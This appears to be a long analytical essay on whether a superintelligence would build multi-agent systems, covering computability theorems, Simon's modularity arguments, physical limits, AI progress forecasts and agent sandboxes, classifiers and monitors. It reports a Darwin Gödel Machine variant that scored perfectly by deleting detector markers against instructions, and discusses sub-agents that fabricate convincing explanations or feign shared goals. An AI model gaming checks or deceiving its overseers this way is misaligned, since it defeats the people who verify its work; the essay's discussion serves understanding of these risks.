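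In the second Fermat run, Anthropic removed the project map and the researcher's guidance, both of which had helped the agents do the work. But it still ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. A proof counted only once Lean had accepted it.

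Verification can belong to either kind. The evaluator in the application harness caught mistakes when the generator was error-prone, but it was a waste of money where the generator was reliable. Lean's checker caught mistakes too, but it also let mathematicians accept the result without having to trust the agents. That would be useful even if the agents never made an error, because no outsider could otherwise be sure they hadn't.

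The argument for permissions doesn't weaken as models improve, because ability alone doesn't determine what a model should do. Two copies of the same model may work for rival firms, and however intelligent they are, nothing in their training determines whose accounts each of them may use, so someone has to decide. A well-behaved model might respect that decision without any enforcement, but a permission enforced from outside also holds if the training went wrong.

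It leaves open how tight the permissions should be, and people have loosened them as models became more reliable. McAteer notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaced human approval of every change with general permission rules in 2025, and expects future harnesses mainly to manage people's attention. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* similarly describes people setting the strategy and Claude carrying it out. In both accounts, people check fewer individual actions but still decide how much the agents may do unchecked.

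Containment measures such as sandboxes also go out of date as models improve, and this is more dangerous than keeping a planner the model no longer needs, which only wastes some of the developer's money. A sandbox is built on the assumption that the model can't get out, and if that stops being true, the developer may not find out until something has gone wrong. Better models therefore create more design work here, and Martin says that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

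Automated design makes the problem worse. A search that keeps whatever scores well may drop an approval step that slows the system down, unless the score rewards that step or the search can't edit it. In a small example, Zhang and colleagues had the Darwin Gödel Machine work on a fault in which agents claimed to have used tools they had never run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone.

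## Whether a best design exists, and whether it would have parts

Computer scientists have known since 1967 that some problems have no best program. Yet both sides of the dispute talk as if there were a best possible design. Meyerson and Qiu tell engineers that their arrangements are far from it, and in Alternative View 3 a superintelligence optimizes everything.

### Problems with no fastest program

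That year Manuel Blum published the speed-up theorem. He proved that for any degree of speed-up a computer can calculate, there is a problem for which every program has an alternative that is faster by that degree on all but finitely many inputs. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on a blog about computational complexity, gives the example of a problem where any program taking *t* steps has an alternative taking log *t*. A trillion steps would shrink to about 40, and the faster program has a faster alternative of its own. The sequence never ends because the running times grow so quickly that there is always more time to save on large enough inputs.

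Theorists build such problems on purpose. Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, surveys the proofs, which follow roughly this recipe:

1. Number all possible programs, and give each one a time budget for every input. Programs later in the list get much smaller budgets.
2. Go through the inputs in order. The first time a program finishes within its budget, define the correct answer so that it differs from that program's output.
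3. Any program that really solves the problem must then exceed its budget every time, or its answer would be wrong somewhere.

Working out the answers this way is slow, mostly because of the programs at the start of the list, which have the largest budgets. But the recipe can catch each program only once, so a faster solver can skip the first hundred and look up the few answers they affected in a stored table. A solver that skips the first thousand is even faster.

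But nobody can calculate how long the table has to be, because there is no general way to tell which of the skipped programs the recipe will ever catch. Blum later proved that no procedure can, given any program for such a problem, produce the faster one. So even a superintelligence could not build a perfect optimizer, which would turn every program into its fastest equivalent.

This matters less in practice than it may seem. The speedup may appear only on inputs too large for anyone to use, and van Emde Boas thought these artificial problems were highly unlikely to coincide with mathematically interesting ones. In a comment under *Favorite Theorems*, a reader points to a milder version in matrix multiplication, a problem people do care about. Coppersmith and Winograd proved that no algorithm built from a fixed set of identities of the standard type reaches the lowest exponent that such algorithms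 can approach, so there is always a slightly better one.

### Optimal, apart from a constant

For many other problems, a program that is optimal in the limit does exist. Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, works when an answer is hard to find but quick to check, such as the two prime factors of a large number. It runs every possible program at once and checks their outputs.

A simple variant gives the first program every second step, the second program half of the remaining steps, and so on down the list. If program number *k* can find the answer in *t* steps, the search needs at most about 2^*k* × *t* steps. The factor 2^*k* stays the same however large the inputs become, so in the limit the search's running time grows no faster than the best program's. But if the best program is 30th on the list and takes one second, the search can take 34 years. Levin's version divides the time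 according to the programs' lengths, and a program of *l* bits is slowed by a factor of 2^*l*. For a program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the factor is roughly 10^30.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced this factor with 5. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the main idea as searching through proofs instead of programs. Hutter's algorithm spends a tenth of its time writing out every proof in order of length. Whenever a proof shows that some program solves the problem within some time limit, the algorithm adds that program to a list. It spends another tenth calculating those limits for the current input. The remaining 80 percent goes to running the program with the lowest limit found so far, restarting with a doubled allowance each time it doesn't finish. The restarts can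 multiply the running time by four, and because only 80 percent of the total time goes to this step, the overall factor is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5.

The total time for an input *x* is at most

5 · *t*(*x*) + *d* · (time needed to calculate *t*(*x*)) + *c*.

Here *t*(*x*) is the proven time limit of any program that provably solves the problem, including programs nobody has discovered yet. The constants *c* and *d* depend on the program but not on the input. Blum's theorem doesn't contradict this result, because the algorithm excludes programs that have no proof.

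The constants make it useless in practice. If the shortest suitable proof is *l* bits long, *c* contains the factor 40 × 2^(*l*+1). For a proof of 1,000 bits, which would fit on two lines of text, that is more than 10^302 steps. A computer running since the Big Bang at a billion billion steps a second would have completed fewer than 10^36.

A person has already designed an algorithm that no superintelligence could beat by more than a factor of about five in the limit, at least on well-defined problems whose solutions come with proofs and quickly calculated time limits. But its constants are so large that nobody would run it, which shows the problem with ranking designs by asymptotic analysis alone, as Meyerson and Qiu sometimes seem to do. Their examples hold up better because the constants in them are ordinary, but someone has to check the constants each time. Hutter calls the work on this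 algorithm a warning about notation that hides constants, and asks whether searching for the asymptotically fastest programs will typically lead to ones that are slow at practical sizes. The new 3SUM algorithm, with its enormous constants, is another reason to suspect that it will.

A superintelligence's advantage would be in shrinking the constants that the notation leaves out. Hutter suggests that cleverer theorem provers could do this, since they wouldn't have to write out every proof. A large part of research ability is being good at guessing which proofs and programs are worth trying. Hutter says the theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems, such as writing a useful market analysis.

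### The best program for one machine

A more useful standard asks for the best program that a particular machine can run. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call this bounded optimality. In symbols, the bounded-optimal program is

*l*_opt = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all programs *l* that machine *M* can run,

where *V* is the average score that the program earns on that machine in the set of situations *E*.

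A machine with finite memory always has a best possible program. Russell and Subramanian give the example of chess under tournament rules on a computer with eight megabytes of memory. The memory holds about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits. Because that number is finite, at least one program must have the highest expected score. Blum's theorem doesn't apply here because it requires inputs of unlimited size. This argument shows that a best program exists but not how to find it, and Russell and Subramanian say they can't yet identify it.

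They arrived at this definition because the alternatives are impossible to meet in practice. A chess program that always works out the right move might take 10^50 times too long. It could first choose which lines of play to examine, but choosing also takes time, and finding the best way to use that time is often harder than finding a good move. A superintelligence would have the same problem, since calculating the ideal amount of effort for a single-digit addition would take more effort than the addition is worth. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by judging the whole program, including its habits and shortcuts, by its results over many decisions.

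Russell and Subramanian could prove which program is best for very simple machines, such as a mail sorter that chooses among rules for reading handwritten addresses. Slower rules are more accurate, but the next letter may arrive before they finish. If the time until the next letter is known exactly, the best program is the single most accurate rule that fits. If the arrival times vary, it can be better to run several rules in turn, quick ones first, so that some answer is ready whenever the next letter comes. Whether the best program has one component or several therefore depends on how regularly letters arrive. In a simulation with a letter every ten seconds on average, the best sequence beat the best single rule by about 7 percent on the same machine.

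Getting close to the best design can also take much less computation than Levin's and Hutter's constants suggest. Suppose a designer has the best programs for fixed deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of time. Running them one after another on a machine four times as fast does at least as well as the best program for any given pattern of deadlines.

These results don't help human designers much. Alternative View 3 only requires a superintelligence to produce better designs than people do, which it can do without finding the best design or knowing how far away it is. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is useful to Google whether or not a better rule exists. The theorems do undermine any argument that assumes a superintelligence would produce an optimal system and then infers the design from what such a system would look like. The question of whether the design would have parts therefore has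 to be about very good designs that a finite machine could find and run.

### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made the classic argument that such designs have parts. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Customers keep phoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces, combines ten of those into a larger one, and makes the watch from ten of the larger ones. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

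Suppose either man has a 1 percent chance of being interrupted each time he adds a piece. Tempus has a chance of 0.99^1000, or about 44 in a million, of finishing a watch he starts. Hora has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies for each watch, but he finishes about nine out of ten assemblies without interruption.

Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. That is about twice the right figure, according to Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If *p* is the chance of an interruption, the expected number of steps to finish an assembly of *k* pieces is

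((1 − *p*)^(−*k*) − 1) / *p*.

With *p* = 0.01, this gives 2,316,257 steps for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, a ratio of 1,973. At one step a minute, Hora makes a watch in 20 hours and Tempus in more than four years.

The same formula shows how much depends on the interruptions:

| Chance of interruption per piece | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 |
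| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,005 | 1,110 |

Hora's method needs at least 1,110 steps because he also has to put the subassemblies together, so Tempus is faster once interruptions are rarer than about one in 5,000 steps. A superintelligence that rarely lost its place would have less need of subassemblies for a job of this size, but it would presumably take on bigger jobs. With 100,000 pieces and one interruption in 10,000 steps, Tempus needs about 220 million steps and Hora about 111,000.

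Both men's watches are equally good, so the story is about how quickly someone can build a complex thing, not how well it works afterwards. Simon used it to explain why nature is full of parts within parts, such as cells in tissues and tissues in organs. He argued that, of the possible complex forms, these are the ones that had time to evolve. An intelligent designer who could reach other forms might find a better one. Saltzer also lists drawbacks of hierarchy that Simon's paper doesn't mention. A hierarchy may need more components or rule out a function the system needs, and the right one can be very hard to pick out from thousands of plausible wrong ones.

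### Weak links between strong clusters

Simon's more general idea is near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions inside each part are strong and those between parts are weak, though not negligible. His example is a well-insulated building divided into rooms by fairly good walls, with each room divided into cubicles by flimsy ones. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out within hours, almost independently of the others, while the whole building takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change.

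Simon admits that almost no conceivable systems have this property. Another of his examples suggests that it is still valuable to a designer. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and opening it by blind trial takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough.

A machine trying to improve its own design is in a similar position. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues that if its architecture is nearly decomposable, it can split the search for a better version into far smaller searches, one for each module and one for the connections between them. If everything affects everything else, a change that helps in one place may do damage anywhere, so the machine can't judge a change to one part without testing the whole. This gives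 a self-improving superintelligence a reason to prefer a design with separate parts, even if one without them would run slightly better today. Takahashi adds that nobody has yet tested whether a nearly decomposable system can reach human-level ability. Some of what makes a mind capable may not be separable into modules.

### When connections cost something

Simulated evolution gives some evidence of when parts appear without anyone specifying them. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks to detect whether an artificial retina of eight pixels had an object on both its left and right halves. In one set of 50 runs, networks were selected only for correct answers. In another 50, selection also favored fewer and shorter connections, but only a quarter of the time.

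After 25,000 generations, the networks penalized for connections were much more modular, meaning that they had dense clusters with few links between them. They scored 0.42 on a standard measure that compares the connections inside clusters with the number expected by chance, while the other networks scored 0.18. They were also more accurate: the median penalized network was right every time, compared with 98 percent of the time for the median network without the penalty.

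Networks with a connection cost also adapted faster. Clune and colleagues took networks that could perfectly judge whether there was an object on both sides, then changed the question to whether there was one on either side. The networks with a connection cost typically needed three generations to adjust, and the others needed 65. For the opposite change, the figures were 12 and about 222. A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that a connection cost also produced modules within modules. Without the cost, this didn't happen even when the task had that structure.

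Connections in any physical computer take material and energy and add delay, so a superintelligence would be under similar pressure to limit them. It is less clear how far the result carries over, because these networks were tiny and had to be found through random mutation. When Clune and colleagues searched for good networks of every type, they found many non-modular ones that performed perfectly but used a lot of wiring, so selection for performance alone would not favor modules. They also mention the common view that the best possible non-modular design usually outperforms the best possible modular one. Modular networks still won in the experiment, partly because evolution could improve them more easily. A designer that came much closer to the optimum would have less need for designs that are easy to improve, but its wiring would still take material and energy and add delay.

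### Distance

No designer can eliminate the delay in communication between distant parts of a system. Light takes one microsecond to cross 300 metres, roughly the length of a large data centre, and a one-gigahertz processor completes 1,000 cycles in that time. Information from one end of the building is therefore at least 1,000 cycles old when it reaches a processor at the other end, and a request and its reply take at least 2,000 cycles. A processor that has to act before the reply arrives must use the older information it already has.

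Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, studied what this and other physical limits would mean for enormous computers, some as big as planets. The limits apply regardless of the builders' goals or technology. In one design, a nearly solid sphere thousands of kilometres across, the links between processors take up more than 99.9 percent of the volume, even though only one link in a hundred is long-range.

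According to the blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a signal needs up to 2*R*/*c* seconds to cross a sphere of radius *R*, where *c* is the speed of light, and an average of 36*R*/35*c* seconds to travel between two randomly chosen points. For a sphere the size of Jupiter, those times are about 0.47 and 0.24 seconds. At a clock speed of one gigahertz, the average message would take about 240 million cycles.

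The post compares this with the human brain, where signals take up to about 100 milliseconds and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so even the slowest signals arrive within about ten firing cycles. To match that ratio, a computer running at one gigahertz could be no more than three metres across, and one the size of Jupiter would have to slow down to about 20 cycles a second. Packing everything into a smaller space only partly solves the problem, because there are also limits on density and heat.

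A large, fast machine therefore can't think as one unit the way a brain does. Its regions have to work for long stretches on what they already know. The proof that one agent can do everything a group can do doesn't apply here, because it leaves out delays. A machine might try to save time by placing copies of itself where it expects to need them, but Takahashi points out that the copies then have to agree with each other. Known theorems limit how quickly they can be sure to agree. According to one, a single failed process is enough to rule out a guarantee of agreement within any finite time.

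In practice, such systems can usually wait until the failure is repaired. Distance forces a division only when signals take too long to cross the machine for it to respond in time. A superintelligence that spent a year on a proof could easily tolerate half-second delays, and the delays in one that fitted into a small room would be negligible.

### Parts that people might not recognize

There are good reasons, then, to expect a very capable system to have parts, at least if it is big or keeps redesigning itself, but none of these reasons implies that the parts would look like a team of agents.

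The retina task divides naturally into left and right. Yet when Clune and colleagues split each network into its two most distinct modules, the left and right inputs were in separate modules in only 56 percent of the runs with a connection cost. They also tried a task that doesn't divide naturally, because the answer depends on all eight pixels together. The connection cost still made those networks more modular, though less so than on the original task. Even though these networks were small, many had modules that didn't correspond to recognizable subtasks.

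The parts don't have to stay the same either. Hutter's algorithm switches to a different program whenever it finds one with a better guarantee, and some agent systems already create helpers for one job and then delete them. Only the divisions that come from distance are hard to change, and they follow the hardware's layout. Having two halves of a machine 300 metres apart doesn't help an auditor keep private records away from anything that can send email.

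Many parts have no goals. Hora's subassemblies, the mail sorter's rules and the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model don't plan. A superintelligence would have a reason to prefer components like these, because parts with goals create an additional problem.

### Parts that work against each other

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) informally surveys what makes it hard to describe good reasoning in an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent is made of parts, and their aims can differ from its own. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of how to be a unified agent whose subsystems don't work against each other or the whole.

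In their example, an agent that wants to save the world spends much of its time on a subgoal, making money, and sets up a sub-agent that cares only about that. The sub-agent may propose plans that look like harmless business but would destroy the world for more profit. The ledger job could go wrong on a smaller scale if the orchestrator told one agent to leave as few transactions unexplained as possible. A capable agent could succeed by inventing explanations, and it would have a motive to make them convincing to whoever checked the work.

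Neither the watchmaker parable nor Meyerson and Qiu's formulas account for the risk that a part does its job well but pursues the wrong goal. The tokens used in a pass through a small model can be counted, but the formulas have no term for this risk. It also grows with a sub-agent's ability, since a more capable one can do more harm and may be harder to catch. Demski and Garrabrant describe the choices as doing without intelligent subsystems, or else keeping them weak, contained or fully aligned with the agent's goals. Keeping them weak makes them less useful.

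Using a single agent doesn't avoid the problem. Demski and Garrabrant argue that sub-agents can also appear by accident when a system searches through possibilities rich enough to include things that pursue goals. Such a sub-agent has an incentive to look as if it shares the larger system's goals. They give no estimate of how likely this is, and a superintelligence might be much better than people at preventing it. A superintelligence's copies would start out with its goals, but giving one a narrow subgoal could bring the conflict back.

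The danger hardly arises for many tasks, because a component that adds columns or reads addresses has no plans to conceal. It is greatest for open-ended jobs like making money, where a component that couldn't plan for itself would be of little use.

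## Whether progress could stall before superintelligence

People need their own designs until a superintelligence exists, whatever design it would choose. Meyerson and Qiu's first reply to Alternative View 3 is that progress may stall, and their evidence was two press articles from late 2024.

### The slowdown of 2024

*Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) collected reports that the leading companies were gaining less from making their models bigger, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had fallen short of expectations. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, told Booth that the field seemed to be stuck. Anthropic said it saw no such change. Booth left the question open and noted competing interests on all sides. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that GPT-4 had come 33 months after GPT-3. Only 19 months had passed since GPT-4, so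 the lack of a similar advance since then was weak evidence of a slowdown.

The other article, *AI models' slowdown spells end of gold rush era* (Reuters Breakingviews, 2024), was firmer. The columnist Cyran wrote that developers had run out of new training data and were struggling to make models smarter just by spending more. Cyran thought that giving models more time to reason was promising but fell short of what the industry had been predicting.

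Five days later OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with large gains on very hard technical tests. The next day's headlines in The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg still suggested that progress was slowing, according to Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*

The articles may have been right that making models bigger was by itself bringing smaller gains. But much of the progress since then has come from longer reasoning and from training by trial and reward, so AI progress as a whole didn't slow. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, had told Booth to expect something like this, because every tenfold increase in scale requires new innovations.

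### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of progress since then comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can work unattended.

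From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of 2^(12/3.6), or about ten times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated the same rate and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. That slowdown hasn't appeared yet. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, another forecaster recalled guessing at the start of the year that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by year's end, with a range of 15 to 40. METR's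 figure fits that guess well, though the tasks have changed.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning a 27-hour horizon into 12 or 62 hours.

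METR also leaves out work that people could easily split up. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Horizons therefore measure how much a model can do when people can't easily split up the work for it. They are a poor guide to jobs like MAKER's million-move puzzle, where a weak model succeeded because people had cut the work into tiny pieces. A longer horizon does remove one reason for trying to split work up.

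None of this can show when growth will end. METR finds that an exponential curve fits its data much better than a straight line, but the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, and small differences in the data then imply very different ceilings. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the problem is more basic, because no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". For the dispute about agent design, it is more useful to ask whether AI can design agents yet.

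### Work that is hard to score

In one of METR's newer tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, a task with no automatic score, and METR's researchers judged the results. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the newest models reached a level METR calls borderline above the bar, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. So AI is improving at this kind of design too, though it still lags.

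Figures from inside the AI companies show a similar lag. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

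Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. Agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap exists because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster.

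A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as it does on the benchmarks, it would be only a year and a half behind. But Naam found that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. This is a bigger problem than the gap itself for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Five months is a short period, but if the pattern holds, the lag will keep growing.

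### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A stall becomes less likely if each model helps build the next. To study this at Anthropic, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

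The main public evidence is an internal index of benchmark scores. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes findings that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. So far the AI has mostly assisted researchers and has made few advances alone.

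The philosopher Toby Ord gets a different estimate from the same scores, a speed-up of about 1.4. He allows for the fact that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Other critics note that Anthropic's gains look smaller compared with its rivals' than with its own past, so it may partly have been catching up. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and spending can't keep multiplying forever.

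Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. They were the main evidence that Anthropic let it publish. The company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers, and also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment about bottlenecks, which a forecast of a stall depends on. "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," said Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

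Still, the critics dispute how much progress has sped up and why. Even Ord's figure is a speedup, whereas Meyerson and Qiu cited a slowdown.

### What could run out

Each of the four routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe is uncertain for its own reasons:

- **More computing power, larger models and more data.** Nobody knows how increases in scale will translate into new abilities.
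- **New methods.** Breakthroughs are hard to predict, and so are the obstacles they would bring.
- **Large groups of agents.** Researchers understand poorly how abilities emerge from many interacting agents.
- **AI that improves AI.** There is no precedent from which to forecast, and growth could explode or taper off.

Researchers can pursue the four routes in parallel, and progress on one may help another. Progress would stall for long only if something blocked all four, such as a shortage of a resource they share.

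Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly trends: better algorithms give a threefold gain, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and spending on chips grows 2.5-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down. If spending stopped growing, effective computing power would still grow 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3), so progress that depended on it would slow considerably but not stop.

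A shortage of electricity may end the growth in chips. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Enlit World reported in April that they used about 485 in 2025. The agency says that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back growth, and that some planned projects will never go ahead.

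On that projection, electricity use grows about 16 percent a year. The trends in chips and spending multiply computing power by 3.75 a year, or by about 740 over five years. More efficient chips and a larger share of electricity for AI can close part of that gap, but the trend in computing power seems unlikely to last until 2030.

**Training data.** Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Training today's models on their own output can make them worse. More capable models might produce better data through simulations, search and practice on tasks. Progress since Cyran's column shows that a shortage of new text needn't stop improvement.

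**Experiments.** An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but a large training run still takes as long as the chips take to run it, and physical tests happen in real time. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of data, algorithmic ideas or computing power for experiments would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power. They value the agents highly, but evidently wouldn't trade most of their computing power for them.

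**Ideas.** Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out, which sets up a race with the help that AI provides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next generation of models takes 12 months and that each later one requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If every generation makes research 1.3 times as productive, the waits get longer, and the fifth takes about 21 months. If every generation makes research twice as productive, each wait is three quarters of the previous one, and the fifth takes less than four months. An endless series of such waits would add up to only

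12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months.

This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, where growth becomes infinite in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues expect physical limits to make any real growth level off long before then. They also stress that the two rates are hard to measure early on, when a small difference between them can decide the outcome.

Companies or governments could also choose to stop progress. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. A pause would give human designers the same extra time as a technical limit would, for as long as everyone kept to it.

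Supplies of electricity and chips look like the firmest of these limits, but they seem likely to slow growth towards the end of the decade rather than stop it now.

### Forecasts of different things

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are answering different questions. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, whose panel included superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. Later that month, Erdil gave his estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published.

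| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it does so this century | Median 2050 |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
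| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Shlegeris | AI companies build superintelligence within the next year | About one in three |

The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic. Patel had earlier thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI advanced rapidly in mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

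The relevant milestone for human designers is AI matching the best AI researchers. The panel was asked when AI would outdo strong professionals in every such occupation, so its date depends on the occupation that takes longest. AI could take over the design of agent systems many years before it surpassed the best lawyers or managers. Someone who accepts the panel's median of 2050 therefore can't assume that human designs will be useful for another 24 years.

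### What a design is worth while it lasts

Design work pays only from its completion until something better replaces it. In an example with invented figures, a company that checks ledgers with agents considers two projects. The first is a quick fix, which is to find the best number of transactions per agent. It takes a month, costs $20,000 and then saves $10,000 a month. The second is to develop a general method for dividing any large job. It takes two years, costs $1 million and then saves $100,000 a month. The example assumes that both become worthless as soon as a superintelligence arrives.

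| | It arrives in one year | It arrives in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | Gain of $90,000 | Gain of $1.17 million |
| General method | Loss of $1 million | Gain of $8.6 million |

The quick fix pays for itself in three months, so it is worth making under almost any forecast of AI progress. A new model might make it redundant before a superintelligence does, as new models did to parts of Anthropic's harness, but if that happened after six months, the fix would already have earned $30,000.

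The general method breaks even after 34 months, which is October 2029 counting from December 2026. Someone who expects AI to overtake the best researchers around the end of 2030 could therefore still fund it. If AI overtook them after only one year, the method would not break even. If those are the only two possibilities, the method is worth funding when the chance of the later date is above about 10 percent, and it beats the quick fix above about 13 percent. Meyerson and Qiu's first reply therefore needs only a modest chance of a stall to justify the work, as long as the possible gain is much larger than the cost.

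The general method pays off only if the company's workload grows about as fast as the price of AI falls, which is an unstated assumption in the example. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold every year. At that rate, if the workload stayed fixed, a saving of $100,000 a month today would shrink to about $6,000 a month after two years, and all later savings would total less than $60,000.

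Workloads currently seem to be growing quickly enough. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose 62 percent between September and October, to $2,400 at list prices. This kind of growth also favours the savings Meyerson and Qiu look for, which increase faster than the size of the job.

A stall in the underlying models would also make design more valuable. TIME observed that better scaffolding (the harness around a model) can make AI much more capable even if the model itself doesn't improve. But people wouldn't do all of that work, because models that stopped improving today could still search for better algorithms, as AlphaEvolve does, and organize large teams of agents.

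Boundaries meant for safety have to be in place when a dangerous system arrives, so whether they will be useful for long enough to justify the work of building them is the wrong test. If such a system is coming soon, these boundaries are more urgent, but there isn't time for any that take years to build. Mowshowitz considers any plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback if the crucial events come later. For a developer, that favours setting simple permissions now and continuing to work on better ones in case there is time.

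When superintelligence arrives has no bearing on what it would build. If language models stopped improving tomorrow and stayed the same for 50 years, engineers would have 50 years of useful work on modular agent systems. The delay would not weaken Yudkowsky's claim that a single agent is enough in the limit, or Meyerson and Qiu's claim that dividing the work stays necessary. If superintelligence arrived next year, only Meyerson and Qiu's second reply would still apply.
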